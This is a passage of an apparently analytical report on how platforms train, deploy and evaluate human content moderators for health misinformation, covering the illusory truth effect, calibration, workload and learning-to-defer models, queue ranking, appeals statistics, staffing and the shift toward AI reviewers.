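Outsiders can't compare this list with what moderators learn, because companies publish little about their courses. OpenAI describes the people who read flagged conversations as trained. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention improvements to reviewer training but don't describe them. The reports required by the DSA cover moderators' qualifications, according to the European Commission, but a degree in law or biology doesn't show whether a moderator can spot a misleading risk figure.

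A little more information is available about TaskUs because it has worked with academic researchers. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) describes its moderators as trained to review content in English.

A research project on chatbots shows how much more a company could publish about its reviewers and their preparation. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had clinical psychology students score chatbots' replies to people seeking mental health support. The paper lists each reviewer's background and the cost of every stage. Three experts spent 40 hours writing the manual and agreeing on how to score, introductory sessions and workshops took another 15, and the main reviewing took 163. Preparation took about a quarter of the total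 time, even though the reviewers already had clinical training. Reviewers had nearly two and a half minutes per reply.

### Believing what you have seen before

Moderators who review health claims may start to believe false ones, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A moderator may see the same false claim dozens of times in a week. Some former moderators have told reporters that their work gradually led them to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust.

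Lin's group, which included TaskUs employees, tested the effect on 199 of the company's moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. All had worked there for at least three months, and they took part during their shifts. They first saw 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, and rated how interesting each one was. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale.

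The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative increase of 7.1%. The moderators could still tell true headlines from false ones, but seeing a headline once before made them slightly more likely to believe it, and this effect was about the same for true and false headlines.

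The researchers then tested a remedy, first with 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Half the participants in each country rated the first 16 headlines for interest, as before, and the others rated them for accuracy. Later, people who had rated interest gave repeated false headlines higher accuracy ratings than new false ones. This effect disappeared among people who had rated accuracy.

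A second experiment, with 239 other TaskUs moderators, had the same result. In the group that rated interest, repetition raised the accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.09 points on the six-point scale. Asking moderators to judge accuracy when they first saw a headline lowered the effect of repetition by 0.15 points, enough to remove it. The size of the reduction is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28 points. Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the researchers do not know which group they had been in. The larger experiments with the public make the finding much more convincing.

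Participants rated headlines in one sitting rather than making live moderation decisions, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone's posts or accounts. The experiments did not test whether the protection lasts until the next day, or whether it works when reviewers have 19 seconds per item and a target to meet. The effect could be larger at work, because earlier research found that it grows with further exposures, or smaller, if moderators are already thinking about accuracy.

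Many moderators probably don't ask themselves whether a claim is true, since someone who matches posts to a list only has to check whether the claim is on it. Lin and colleagues suggest that companies occasionally have moderators judge the accuracy of a post even when their main task is something else. A two-second question on one item in 20 would add two and a half minutes to a shift of 1,500 items. That is little enough time to make the idea worth trying, but participants in the experiments judged every headline they saw in the first round, so an occasional question might protect moderators less.

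The finding also matters for how a company teaches its list of false claims, because a slide show that repeats 80 of them exposes trainees to each one again. Asking trainees to judge each claim before seeing the answer would fit the evidence better.

### Practising on known cases

Companies can also train reviewers with calibration sessions, in which several people judge the same items separately, then compare their answers and discuss the differences. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how software applies moderation rules to pictures and text, included a calibration phase for the people labelling its examples. The purpose was "not to force agreement on inherently ambiguous cases" but to agree on what counts as enough evidence. This seems right for health claims as well, because reviewers who are taught to give the same answer about a drug that nobody has studied properly will look reliable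 without knowing any more about it.

Badawi and colleagues tested a calibration workshop with seven reviewers, who scored a set of chatbot replies, discussed their disagreements at the workshop and then scored again. Six moved closer to the experts' answers, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points, and one moved slightly further away. No comparison group did the second round without the workshop, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The six reviewers whom the researchers kept matched the experts on 78.8% of the scores.

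Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong by their employer's standard. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) trained two people to judge how one Chinese government policy changed another. The trainees studied 90 worked examples with written reasons, then took a test of 30 deliberately difficult pairs of policies. They agreed with each other on 20 pairs, but one matched the answer key on only five and the other on only four.

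The main problem was the answer key. An earlier annotator had used a looser rule for when two policies are related than the one the trainees learned. A platform could make the same mistake by testing its moderators on posts that it labelled before a rule changed. A moderator who knows YouTube's current vaccine rules would fail a test based on the 2021 rules, and retraining might lead her to enforce the old ones. Every test item needs a date and a check against the current rules. Agreement also doesn't show how much Chang's training helped, because two earlier coders had agreed about equally well on an easier set.

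Explaining the right answer after each practice case is an obvious addition to training. The experiment in *Venire* (2024), a system that helps online communities send difficult posts to a panel of moderators, prepared its crowd workers this way. The practice questions showed what real moderators had decided, with a short explanation. The workers then labelled comments themselves, but the experiment did not test whether the practice helped.

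Some indirect evidence suggests that feedback helps. In the online game Bad News, players learn the tricks of people who spread misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* found no evidence that the game made people better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones. One possible reason is that the game teaches players to spot fakes but gives them little practice with true news. Another is that reputable newspapers use some of the same tricks, such as polarising language. The paper cites other research in which exercises with feedback after the game did improve people's judgement. A course for moderators should therefore include plenty of accurate posts that look suspicious, such as correct warnings about side effects.

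### Tips and courses

Short lists of tips are the cheapest form of training, but they can make people more suspicious of accurate claims as well as inaccurate ones. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate* (Lyons, King and Kaphingst, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,200 American adults received tips for recognising biased, overblown, amateurish or sales-driven health news. Participants then saw 18 real cancer headlines, 12 of them accurate. The tips lowered belief in the inaccurate headlines by 5.6% and in the accurate ones by 7.6%, so people became no better at telling them apart. A moderator who reacted the same way would take down a few more true posts as well as a few more false ones.

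The tips were a shortened version of an interactive course, and only 49% of the people who read them answered all three comprehension questions correctly. The full course might work better. Lyons and colleagues also tested Facebook's general tips for spotting false news, which had little effect on belief in the cancer headlines but made people somewhat more selective about which ones they would share.

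Teaching people about their own biases has had a small benefit. *The impact of confirmation bias awareness on mitigating susceptibility to misinformation* describes an experiment with about 1,500 people, some of whom learned about the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. They became slightly better at recognising fake news, and no worse at recognising true news. Overall, their ability to tell the two apart improved by 0.11 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who learned about the bias would outscore a random person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

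Longer courses have done much better. In Kenya, Chesire and colleagues randomly chose 40 of 80 secondary schools to teach ten 40-minute lessons on judging claims about treatments. At the end of the term, 62% of pupils in those schools passed a test on applying the ideas, compared with 34% in the other schools. Pupils needed only nine right answers out of 18 multiple-choice questions to pass.

#### Do the gains last?

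A year later, 53% of the Kenyan pupils who had taken the lessons passed, compared with 32% of the others. The advantage had shrunk from about 27 percentage points to about 21. In Rwanda, 50.5% of pupils who had taken the lessons passed after a year, compared with 19.5% of the others, according to *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* also found a lasting benefit for Ugandan children aged 10 to 12. Those who had taken the lessons scored 69% on average, compared with 53% for the others.

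The effect of the podcast for Ugandan parents faded faster than that of the pupils' lessons. After a year, 47% of the podcast listeners passed their test, against 39.5% of parents who had heard ordinary public health announcements. Allowing for lucky guesses, the listeners' average score had fallen by 29% since the first test. Semakula and colleagues suggest that more active practice would help people remember. The parents had mainly listened, while the pupils had lessons with a teacher, but the two groups differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

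The Kenyan teachers may be the best guide to how moderators would respond to training. They were educated adults who attended a two-day workshop and then used the material in their work. A year later, 30 of the 33 teachers who took the test got at least 14 of the 18 questions right, compared with seven of the 34 in the other schools. Only 12% of the trained pupils did as well. The numbers are small, and teaching a subject for a term is an unusually good way to learn it. Still, the teachers' results suggest that the effects of a few days of training can last if people keep using what they learned.

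#### Do they survive a quota?

None of these courses and tips came with a test of whether people could use them in a hurry. The Kenyan schools set aside about three hours for the exam, or about ten minutes for each scored question.

The simple model of haste from the section on workload illustrates how a quota might offset the benefit of training. In that model, a reviewer judged an ambiguous comment correctly 84% of the time in 16 seconds. If training made such comments 20% clearer to her, her accuracy would rise to 88%. If her employer then halved her time per comment because she was better trained, her accuracy would fall to 80%, lower than before the course. Training would have to make the comments 41% clearer to make up for the lost time.

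The model probably overestimates how well source-checking works, since it doesn't work at all unless the reviewer has time to open another page and read it. But people usually get faster with practice at recognising claims from a list. A sensible employer would spend first reviewers' training time on recognition and keep the lessons on evidence for specialists. The company could check whether reviewers still use either skill during a normal shift by adding unannounced test posts to the queue some months after the course.

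### Putting experts in charge

A platform could rely less on training if its moderators were already health professionals. *The "Loci" of Misinformation and Its Correction* (Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn, 2023) compared two Italian Facebook groups about mental health, one led by experts and the other by fellow patients. Two psychologists checked 1,534 posts and comments and found misinformation in 21% of those in the expert-led group and 32% of those in the peer-led group. In the expert-led group, somebody corrected the misinformation in 36% of the discussions that contained it, compared with 17% in the peer-led group.

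With only one group of each kind, it is impossible to know how much of the difference was due to the moderators. The groups may have attracted different people, and moderators could have deleted posts before the researchers saw them. The definition of misinformation was also broad. More than half of the misinformation consisted of statements that did not suit their context, such as a member suggesting that another might have an anxiety disorder.

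Across both groups, about 25% of moderators' own posts contained misinformation, almost the same share as for ordinary members, although moderators were much more likely to correct other people. Someone who volunteers to lead a health group is therefore not necessarily a reliable judge of health claims.

The study also indicates where training would be most useful. Misinformation appeared in 60% of statements about complementary and alternative medicine and 46% of those that mentioned stopping a treatment, but in only 9% of the advice that offered emotional support. A course that covers only a few topics could start with statements about stopping a treatment.

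Expert leadership may also make members less vulnerable to false claims. Bizzotto, de Bruijn and Schulz (2023), in *Buffering against exposure to mental health misinformation in online communities on Facebook*, surveyed 403 members of Italian mental health groups. Members who reported seeing more misinformation tended to agree with it more, as the illusory truth effect would predict. In peer-led groups, this link was weaker among people who knew more about depression, but that knowledge made little difference in expert-led groups. The survey cannot establish that seeing the claims caused the agreement, since people who believe a claim may be more likely to remember seeing it. Laboratory studies have found the illusory truth effect even for statements that contradict what people know, so a medical degree may not protect a moderator from it.

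### When training changes the statistics

Platforms estimate how common violations are by having reviewers label a sample of what users saw. Training those reviewers differently can change the estimate even if the content stays the same. In March 2026, Meta reported that adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had risen from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. It attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

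In a sample of 100,000 views, that would mean labelling about 100 as violations instead of 65. The newly trained reviewers may have been catching nudity that their colleagues used to miss, which would mean the earlier figures were too low. They may also have become stricter about borderline pictures. Meta calls the training an improvement, but the published figures fit both explanations.

If the newly trained reviewers relabeled part of the earlier sample, Meta could see how much of the rise came from the reviewers. If they found violations in about 0.1% of those older views too, users were probably seeing no more nudity than before. To learn whether the new labels were also more accurate, Meta would need experts to judge the pictures on which the old and new labels differed. The figures may also shift soon because Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports.

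Training moderators in health claims could make a platform's misinformation problem appear to grow, because they will label more posts as misinformation once they can recognise banned claims in slang or jokes. A manager who has promised to reduce the number of labelled posts has a reason to avoid the training, unless the company relabels an old sample afterwards and publishes both figures.

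## How should limited reviewer time be spent?

When a queue holds more than reviewers can read closely, a company can have them skim everything or read fewer items carefully. Skimming everything can catch less harm, even though it sounds safer.

### When reviewing more catches less

In an invented example, software ranks 1,000 flagged items by risk, and 100 of them are harmful. The riskiest 200 include 70 of the harmful items, and the riskiest 400 include 85. A team has one day to review whatever the company sends it, and the rest stays online unread. If the company sends more items, the team has less time for each and catches a smaller share of the harmful ones among them.

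| Items sent to reviewers | Harmful items among them | Share of those caught | Harmful items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| 400 | 85 | 80% | 68 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Reviewers catch five more harmful items when they are sent 400 items instead of 200, but when they are sent all 1,000, they catch 18 fewer than with 400. With all 1,000, they see another 15 harmful items and catch about half of them. But they have less time for each item, so they also catch only half of the other 85 harmful items, about 25 fewer than they would with 400.

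If H(n) is the number of harmful items among the riskiest n, and a(n) is the share of them that reviewers catch, then

harmful items caught = H(n) × a(n)

Sending reviewers more items helps only if the number of harmful items sent grows by a larger factor than the share caught shrinks. For an increase from n items to m, this means H(m) ÷ H(n) must be greater than a(n) ÷ a(m). From 200 to 400 items, the factors are 1.21 and 1.13, so the extra items are worth sending. From 400 to 1,000, they are 1.18 and 1.6, so reviewers would catch fewer harmful items.

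The best number of items to send depends heavily on how much accuracy is assumed to fall as the workload grows, and on how well the software ranks items. If reviewers still caught 70% of the harmful items when sent all 1,000, they would catch 70, and the company should send everything. If they caught only 70% when sent 400, they would catch about 60, and the company should send only 200. If the software ranked items no better than chance, reviewers would catch 18 harmful items when sent 200, 32 when sent 400 and 50 when sent 1,000, so the company should send everything even though reviewers would be rushed.

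A platform could measure this curve for its own reviewers by randomly varying the number of items per shift and counting how many known violations they catch. This method works whether haste or tiredness causes the fall.

### Software that learns when to ask a person

The simplest way to choose cases for people is to send them whatever the classifier is least sure about. That ignores whether a person would do any better. Learning to defer is a family of methods in which software estimates its own chance of being right and the reviewer's, and learns which cases to hand over. The basic objective is to minimise

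chance of a mistake = P(software decides and is wrong) + P(person decides and is wrong)

If reviewer time were unlimited, each case should go to the reviewer or classifier most likely to judge it correctly. If a classifier has a 60% chance of correctly judging a post written in regional slang, and a reviewer who doesn't know the slang has a 55% chance, the classifier should decide. If a colleague who grew up with the slang has a 95% chance, she should decide instead.

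#### Reviewers with limited time

This rule would send every case to one reviewer if she were better than the software and all her colleagues on every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) proposes DeCCaF, a method that gives each reviewer a maximum or fixed number of cases. One model estimates the right answer to each case, and another estimates each reviewer's chance of getting it right. A solver then looks for the assignment with the highest total expected correctness for the whole batch, within everyone's limits. The models give more weight to more serious mistakes, so the method aims to minimize the total harm from errors.

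Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, some of them fraudulent. In their main scenarios, they weighted a missed fraud about 17.5 times as heavily as the rejection of an honest customer. When the system flagged fewer applications, the weighted error total per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1, was 3.4 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 when people and software got cases at random, and 4.58 when software decided everything. DeCCaF reduced the total by an average of 8.4% across all six scenarios, but in one of them it did no better than random assignment.

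Each test used nine computer-simulated fraud analysts. Their errors depended on the features of a case but not on how many cases they had already seen, so the experiment couldn't show whether limiting how many cases people review makes them more accurate.

#### Reviewers who tire

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add tiredness. Their method, FALCON, tries to maximise the number of correct decisions over a whole session while keeping the share of cases that go to a person within set limits. It keeps count of the cases the person has already handled, because giving her one now may make her less accurate on a harder one later. Their simulated person improves briefly while warming up, and then her accuracy falls:

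accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases she has handled, m is the number of cases at which she has lost half of what she will eventually lose, and k is how steep the fall is.

Averaged over every possible split of the work between person and software, FALCON's accuracy on four sets of images was about one to three percentage points higher than the best rival method's. Sharing the work did better than giving it all to the person or all to the software, but only when the simulated people tired. Likewise, the peak in the example of 1,000 items disappears if accuracy doesn't fall.

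FALCON has not been tested on real people, and some of its simulated ones tire very quickly. In the harshest setting, their accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, whereas the breast-screening experts in the section on workload showed no significant decline in detection over 200 cases. FALCON also did best when Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the decisions in that test were still simulated, and the simulated people never recover during a session. A manager therefore can't use the results to decide whether to give a tired reviewer's next case to software or give the reviewer a break.

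#### Queues that get longer

Sending a post to a human reviewer delays the review of other posts. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose sending a post only if the harm that a correct decision would prevent exceeds the estimated harm from the extra delay. They estimate the harm from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, so when the queue is long, a review must prevent more harm to be justified. A fixed threshold sends too many posts during a rush and leaves reviewers idle in quiet hours.

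Reviewers label only the posts that the classifier sends them. If it always decides a certain kind of post without review, it may never get the labels needed to correct its mistakes on those posts. Lykouris and Weng's method therefore also reserves one place in the review queue for a post whose label would be especially useful for training.

The mathematics behind the rule assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so a platform that used the rule unchanged would count the delay an extra post causes but not the errors it causes if reviewers hurry.

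### Ranking a queue of health claims

Reviewers on Reddit, who are mostly volunteers, often decide for themselves what to review first. The 2025 study *Think about it like you're a firefighter* describes some who work straight through the queue and others who start with the most serious reports, reports from people, or posts that a filter may have removed by mistake. Large companies use software to rank items, and the choice of ranking rule can completely change which health claims a reviewer sees.

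This example uses four invented posts. The company has decided how much harm each claim does per 1,000 views if it breaks the rules: 10 points for the bleach cure, 0.1 for garlic, 2 for the tablets and 20 for the insulin substitute. Wrongly removing any post counts as 1 point of harm per 1,000 views it would have had.

| Post | Chance it breaks a rule | Further views | Expected harm if it stays up | Expected harm if software removes it |
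|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleach cures malaria" | 95% | 20,000 | 190 | 1 |
| "Garlic prevents colds" | 50% | 300,000 | 15 | 150 |
| "My new tablets cause strokes" | 40% | 50,000 | 40 | 30 |
| "Swap your insulin for karela" | 70% | 8,000 | 112 | 2.4 |

Ranking posts by the classifier's uncertainty puts the garlic post first, because its score of 50% is the most uncertain score possible. Ranking by expected reach also puts the garlic post first, although it can do little harm. Ranking by expected harm puts the bleach post first and the insulin post second.

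But if software is allowed to remove posts on its own, even a perfect reviewer could prevent only 1 point of expected harm by checking the bleach post, because that is the expected harm of removing it automatically. For any post, the most a review can prevent is the smaller of the values in the last two columns, which is the quantity Lykouris and Weng weigh against delay. By that measure, the post about tablets comes first, with 30 points, because leaving it up and removing it are both risky. If the company doesn't let software remove health posts, a review can prevent all the expected harm of leaving a post up, and the bleach post comes first again.

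The ranking should also account for how long each review takes. A specialist might need 15 minutes for the claim about tablets, while a first reviewer can recognise the bleach cure in ten seconds. When reviewers are short of time, dividing the harm a review would prevent by the time it takes gives a better order.

Somebody has to set the points, and the ranking depends on them. If a company gives few points to wrongly removing patients' warnings, the ranking will give low priority to preventing that mistake.

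#### How well can software predict reach?

Facebook has ranked posts partly by predicted views. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe a simulator that the company used to try out changes to its queues. One rule favoured posts about civic matters, health and COVID-19:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Each p is the estimated chance that a post is about one of these subjects, and each w is the weight that the company gives the subject. With a weight of 4, a post with a 90% chance of being about health ranks as if it were expected to get 3.6 times as many views. In the simulation, that weight produced at least half of the possible gain in coverage of the three subjects, with only a modest loss elsewhere. Facebook disguised the scale of its results, so outsiders can't tell exactly how large that loss was.

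The formula doesn't ask whether a post is false, so it could also bring up misleading but accurate headlines like the Chicago Tribune's.

Predicting views is hard. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (Gupta, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) used the first 30 minutes of a claim's spread on Twitter to predict how much more people would share it. The number of early shares explained about 31% of the variation in later growth on a logarithmic scale. Adding how the shares branched and when they arrived raised this to 32%. For posts that people were already sharing heavily, the same additions raised the figure from 25% to 40%, but both improvements could be due to chance.

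Without an AI judgement of accuracy, the tone and stance of the first 15 replies were little better than a coin toss at separating true rumours from false ones. Given one of each, the best version of this measure ranked them correctly about 54% of the time. Replies are therefore a poor reason to move a health claim up the queue.

If a video gets half of its remaining views every six hours, like the cancer video in the section on queues, about 6% of those views happen during a 30-minute wait for early data. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) still makes a case for a short wait when nobody can yet tell which videos will spread, because a reviewer who starts at once may spend her time on one that hardly anyone would have watched. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes another option, which is to show a flagged post to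 fewer people until a reviewer gets to it. This makes the wait less harmful if the flag is right, but it also penalises harmless posts before anyone has reviewed them.

Any strict ranking can leave the posts at the bottom unread for weeks. In another of Facebook's simulations, posts gained priority as they waited. As the company gave waiting time more weight, fewer posts missed their deadline, but the most urgent ones waited longer.

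#### When AI reviewers disagree

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether disagreement among AI reviewers could identify posts that need human review. They gave one small language model five sets of instructions, each with a different focus: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each version decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained why. The researchers then checked whether at least four of the five agreed and how similar their explanations were.

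People had also labelled the same 1,000 English comments for hate speech. Their disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.81 when the AI reviewers gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions, 0.73 when both reasons and conclusions differed, and 0.34 when the AI reviewers reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

Ranking comments by both reasons and conclusions placed one of the comments people disagreed about most above an ordinary comment 72% of the time. The figure was 66% for votes alone and 61% for a single model's stated confidence. The advantage disappeared when all five versions had identical instructions.

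The AI reviewers disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a platform could hardly send every disagreement to a person. They gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions on only 127, a more manageable number. But the method predicts which comments people will disagree about, not which ones the software gets wrong or which ones are dangerous. In the health queue, for example, the AI reviewers might all agree on the same outdated advice. And if people disagree about a comment, sending it to one reviewer mostly settles whose opinion counts, so a panel or a clearer rule would do more good. The study did not include professional moderators or measure whether their decisions improved.

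### One expert decision for many posts

Health claims often repeat, so assessing each claim once can save far more time than ranking alone. Suppose 5,000 posts claim that a new drug causes strokes. If specialists spent 15 minutes on each post, they would need 1,250 hours. If a doctor instead spent three hours assessing the claim, and first reviewers spent 15 seconds per post checking that it made that claim, the total would be about 24 hours.

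Gupta and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried something similar with claims about COVID-19 treatments. The earlier system collected posts making the same claim, ranked the claims, and passed them to people who checked them against the platform's policy.

Search software can help the expert find evidence. Gupta and colleagues tested software on 229 claims about COVID-19, and its top five results included a relevant scientific document for 74% of them. The top 20 sentences it found included the right one for only 58% of the claims. The software searched just 347 documents, so it would probably do worse on the whole medical literature. The expert would still have to read the papers, including any that contradict the first one she finds.

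Grouping also multiplies mistakes, because the platform applies the doctor's decision to all 5,000 posts even if it is wrong. Software may group posts that need different decisions, such as a claim that vaccines cause heart attacks and a father's account of his son's myocarditis, or a false claim and a news report debunking it. A reviewer should therefore check a random sample of each group. The platform should also record which posts relied on which decision, so that it can restore or relabel the affected posts together if the evidence changes.

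Experts should first review new claims that appear in many posts. Ranking posts individually by reach would miss a claim that appears in 5,000 posts with 200 views each, even though those posts get a million views in total.

### How can a company tell whether review is working?

#### Known cases

Teams can also use inserted violations to measure how many real ones reviewers catch, and a small number is enough. At 1,500 items per shift, inserting 1% means 15 test posts.

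A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 inserted violations could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 67% to 89%, so managers who rank individual reviewers on tests this small will reward a lot of luck. With 400 inserted violations spread over a team, the uncertainty in the team's catch rate shrinks to about four percentage points either way.

The test posts also need to resemble the posts in the real queue. If reviewers can recognise a test post by its age or style, they will review it more carefully than usual.

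#### Blind second review

In blind second review, another person judges an item without seeing the first decision. A company should include items that the first reviewer dismissed, since these contain the missed violations. Repeating 5% of reviews adds 5% to the work.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can give an estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose they read the same batch separately. One finds 80 violations, the other finds 75, and 60 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 60 of the first one's 80, or 75%. If she found 75% of all the violations in the batch, the total is 100. Together they found 95, which leaves about five that neither found.

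This works only if the two reviewers make mistakes independently and everything they found really was a violation. If neither knows the slang for a dangerous drug, both will miss the same posts, and the estimate will be too low. Facebook has developed statistical software called CLARA that uses reviewers' decisions to estimate both how common violations are and how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, according to Makhijani and colleagues.

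#### Agreement and fair comparisons

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, but a sudden fall in their agreement, as measured by kappa, is a useful warning that a guideline is unclear or a new kind of post has appeared.

Comparing reviewers by their error rates is unfair if software gives the best reviewers the hardest cases. Their error rates will rise as a result, and a manager may conclude that they are getting worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone randomly chosen cases and comparing them on those. The results would also show whether the software's estimates of each reviewer are out of date.

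#### Delay

The average delay can be short even when some dangerous posts wait for days. On Bluesky, a social network, many posts about self-harm received a warning label within seconds, but the slowest 5% of these labels took days, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). Software probably applied the fast labels, and people seem to have been involved in the slow ones. To know how its reviewers are doing, a company should measure their cases separately from automated ones and report the delay for the slowest tenth as well as the average. For health claims, it should also count the views each post received before the decision.

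#### Appeals

Appeals are the quality check that outsiders can most easily see. But people choose whether to appeal, so a figure like the nearly 5% of COVID-19 removals that Meta reversed doesn't measure the error rate.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, so its true error rate is 10%. People appeal 30% of the wrong removals and 5% of the correct ones, which makes 750 appeals. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it restores 300 posts. That is 40% of the appeals and 3% of the removals, neither of which is close to the true error rate of 10%.

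In the EU, users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA, whose decision does not bind the platform. These cases have been through even more selection. Suppose the platform wrongly rejects 100 of the 300 justified appeals. If 20 of those users and 20 with unjustified complaints go to a dispute body, it will find against the platform in half of its cases, even though only about 8% of all the posts still down were wrong removals. A high reversal rate at a dispute body is good evidence that the platform's appeals process misses mistakes, but it does not mean that half of all removals are wrong.

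Reversal rates can mislead about how often a platform makes mistakes. A platform can lower its rate by having appeal reviewers approve the original decisions without reading them. Users may also win because they supplied context that the first reviewer never had, or because the rule changed in the meantime. Few people will appeal to have a stranger's harmful post taken down. To estimate its error rate, a platform should have experts judge a random sample of removals and a random sample of posts it left up. Appeals are more useful for finding particular mistakes and the rules that cause them.

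### Caseloads, reading time and rotation

#### Caseload limits

Limits on the number of cases each reviewer handles have the best evidence, although it comes mainly from studies of patent examiners and radiologists. Nobody has shown what limit would suit moderators.

Cutting a moderator's load from 1,500 items a shift to 750 would give her 38 seconds for each instead of 19. The company would then need twice as many moderators to read every item, or it could keep the same staff and leave half of the items unread. Leaving items unread may be worthwhile when software ranks them well. In the example of 1,000 items, skipping the 600 ranked lowest freed enough attention for reviewers to catch 18 more harmful ones. The company would still have to sample the unread items to check that the ranking works.

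A daily quota that counts items can backfire, because moderators will still prefer the easy ones. Counting expected reading time instead would give a moderator who reviews a conversation that takes 20 minutes to read the same credit as one who reviews 60 comments at 20 seconds each.

#### Minimum reading time

A company could also set a minimum time before reviewers can decide on each item. This is easy to program, but it can waste a lot of reviewers' time. If 1,200 of the 1,500 items a moderator reviews each shift are obvious and take ten seconds each, a 20-second minimum would waste more than three hours of the shift.

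A minimum review time would make more sense if it applied only to long conversations, threats and unfamiliar health claims. Even then, the evidence for it is indirect. Experiments with headlines show that people judge worse when they must hurry, but not that they judge better when they have to wait for a button to unlock. A reviewer with a quota may spend the wait looking at another screen. Reducing the quota for these cases should come first because it removes the reason to hurry.

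#### Rotation and breaks

Rotating reviewers between kinds of content might reduce boredom and exposure to disturbing material, but the study that linked missed targets to mind wandering did not test this. The breast-screening results also do not clearly show whether frequent breaks protect accuracy.

A ten-minute break every hour takes up a sixth of the shift, so the company would need 20% more staff to do the same amount of reading. It may owe reviewers those breaks for their health, whether or not the breaks improve accuracy. Rotating reviewers between subjects takes less time but requires more training, and reviewers may confuse the subjects' rules. One clear operational benefit is that reviewers who know several queues can help wherever a rush occurs.

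#### Hiring

A little spare capacity can prevent long waits, so a manager trying to eliminate idle time could easily delay decisions. In one of Facebook's simulations, changing which teams covered which queues raised the share of available time that reviewers spent on cases from 96.4% to 99.6%, but the average wait for a decision rose from about three minutes to 22.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates the effect of adding reviewers. Its researchers collected hateful tweets from one day in 2022 and found that 80% were still online five months later. Tweets with more engagement were no more likely to be gone. The researchers then simulated reviewers who start with the tweets that score highest on predicted hate and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported for each language, this would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful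 tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

A large company could afford that, so short staffing seems to be at least partly a choice. The estimate assumes that reviewers act soon after a post goes up, and it covers only written hate speech. Difficult health claims would cost more per post to review because they need specialists.

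Hiring helps for a limited time if the number of flags keeps growing by a percentage each year. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates how long extra capacity lasts:

extra years = ln(increase in capacity) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff offsets 2.6 years of growth. Even a permanent 95% cut in the work offsets only 11.4 years. The 30% rate is an assumption, and the work may grow much more slowly on a platform whose audience has stopped growing. But AI makes it easier to produce posts, reports and appeals, so rapid growth is a real risk.

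Naito argues for slowing the growth in material to review, such as by limiting how much each person can submit. The proposal is meant for patents, court filings and scientific papers, where a delay is often tolerable. A platform could limit how many appeals one account files in a day, but it should not apply the same limit to reports of suicide threats, or make a user in danger wait because software has already flagged them that week.

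## Can AI reviewers take over the load?

A company short of reviewers can also use language models to review some of the flagged content. A language model can read a post alongside the written rule, choose an outcome and give a reason, while a conventional classifier only scores the post. It also doesn't tire, and if the number of flags doubles, the company can pay for more computing power instead of hiring.

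### The cuts at Meta and TikTok

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and rely less on outside moderation firms. Accenture is one such firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still check the systems and make the most complex and serious decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts.

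In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company wanted them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected this to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta denies that saving money is the reason for the change.

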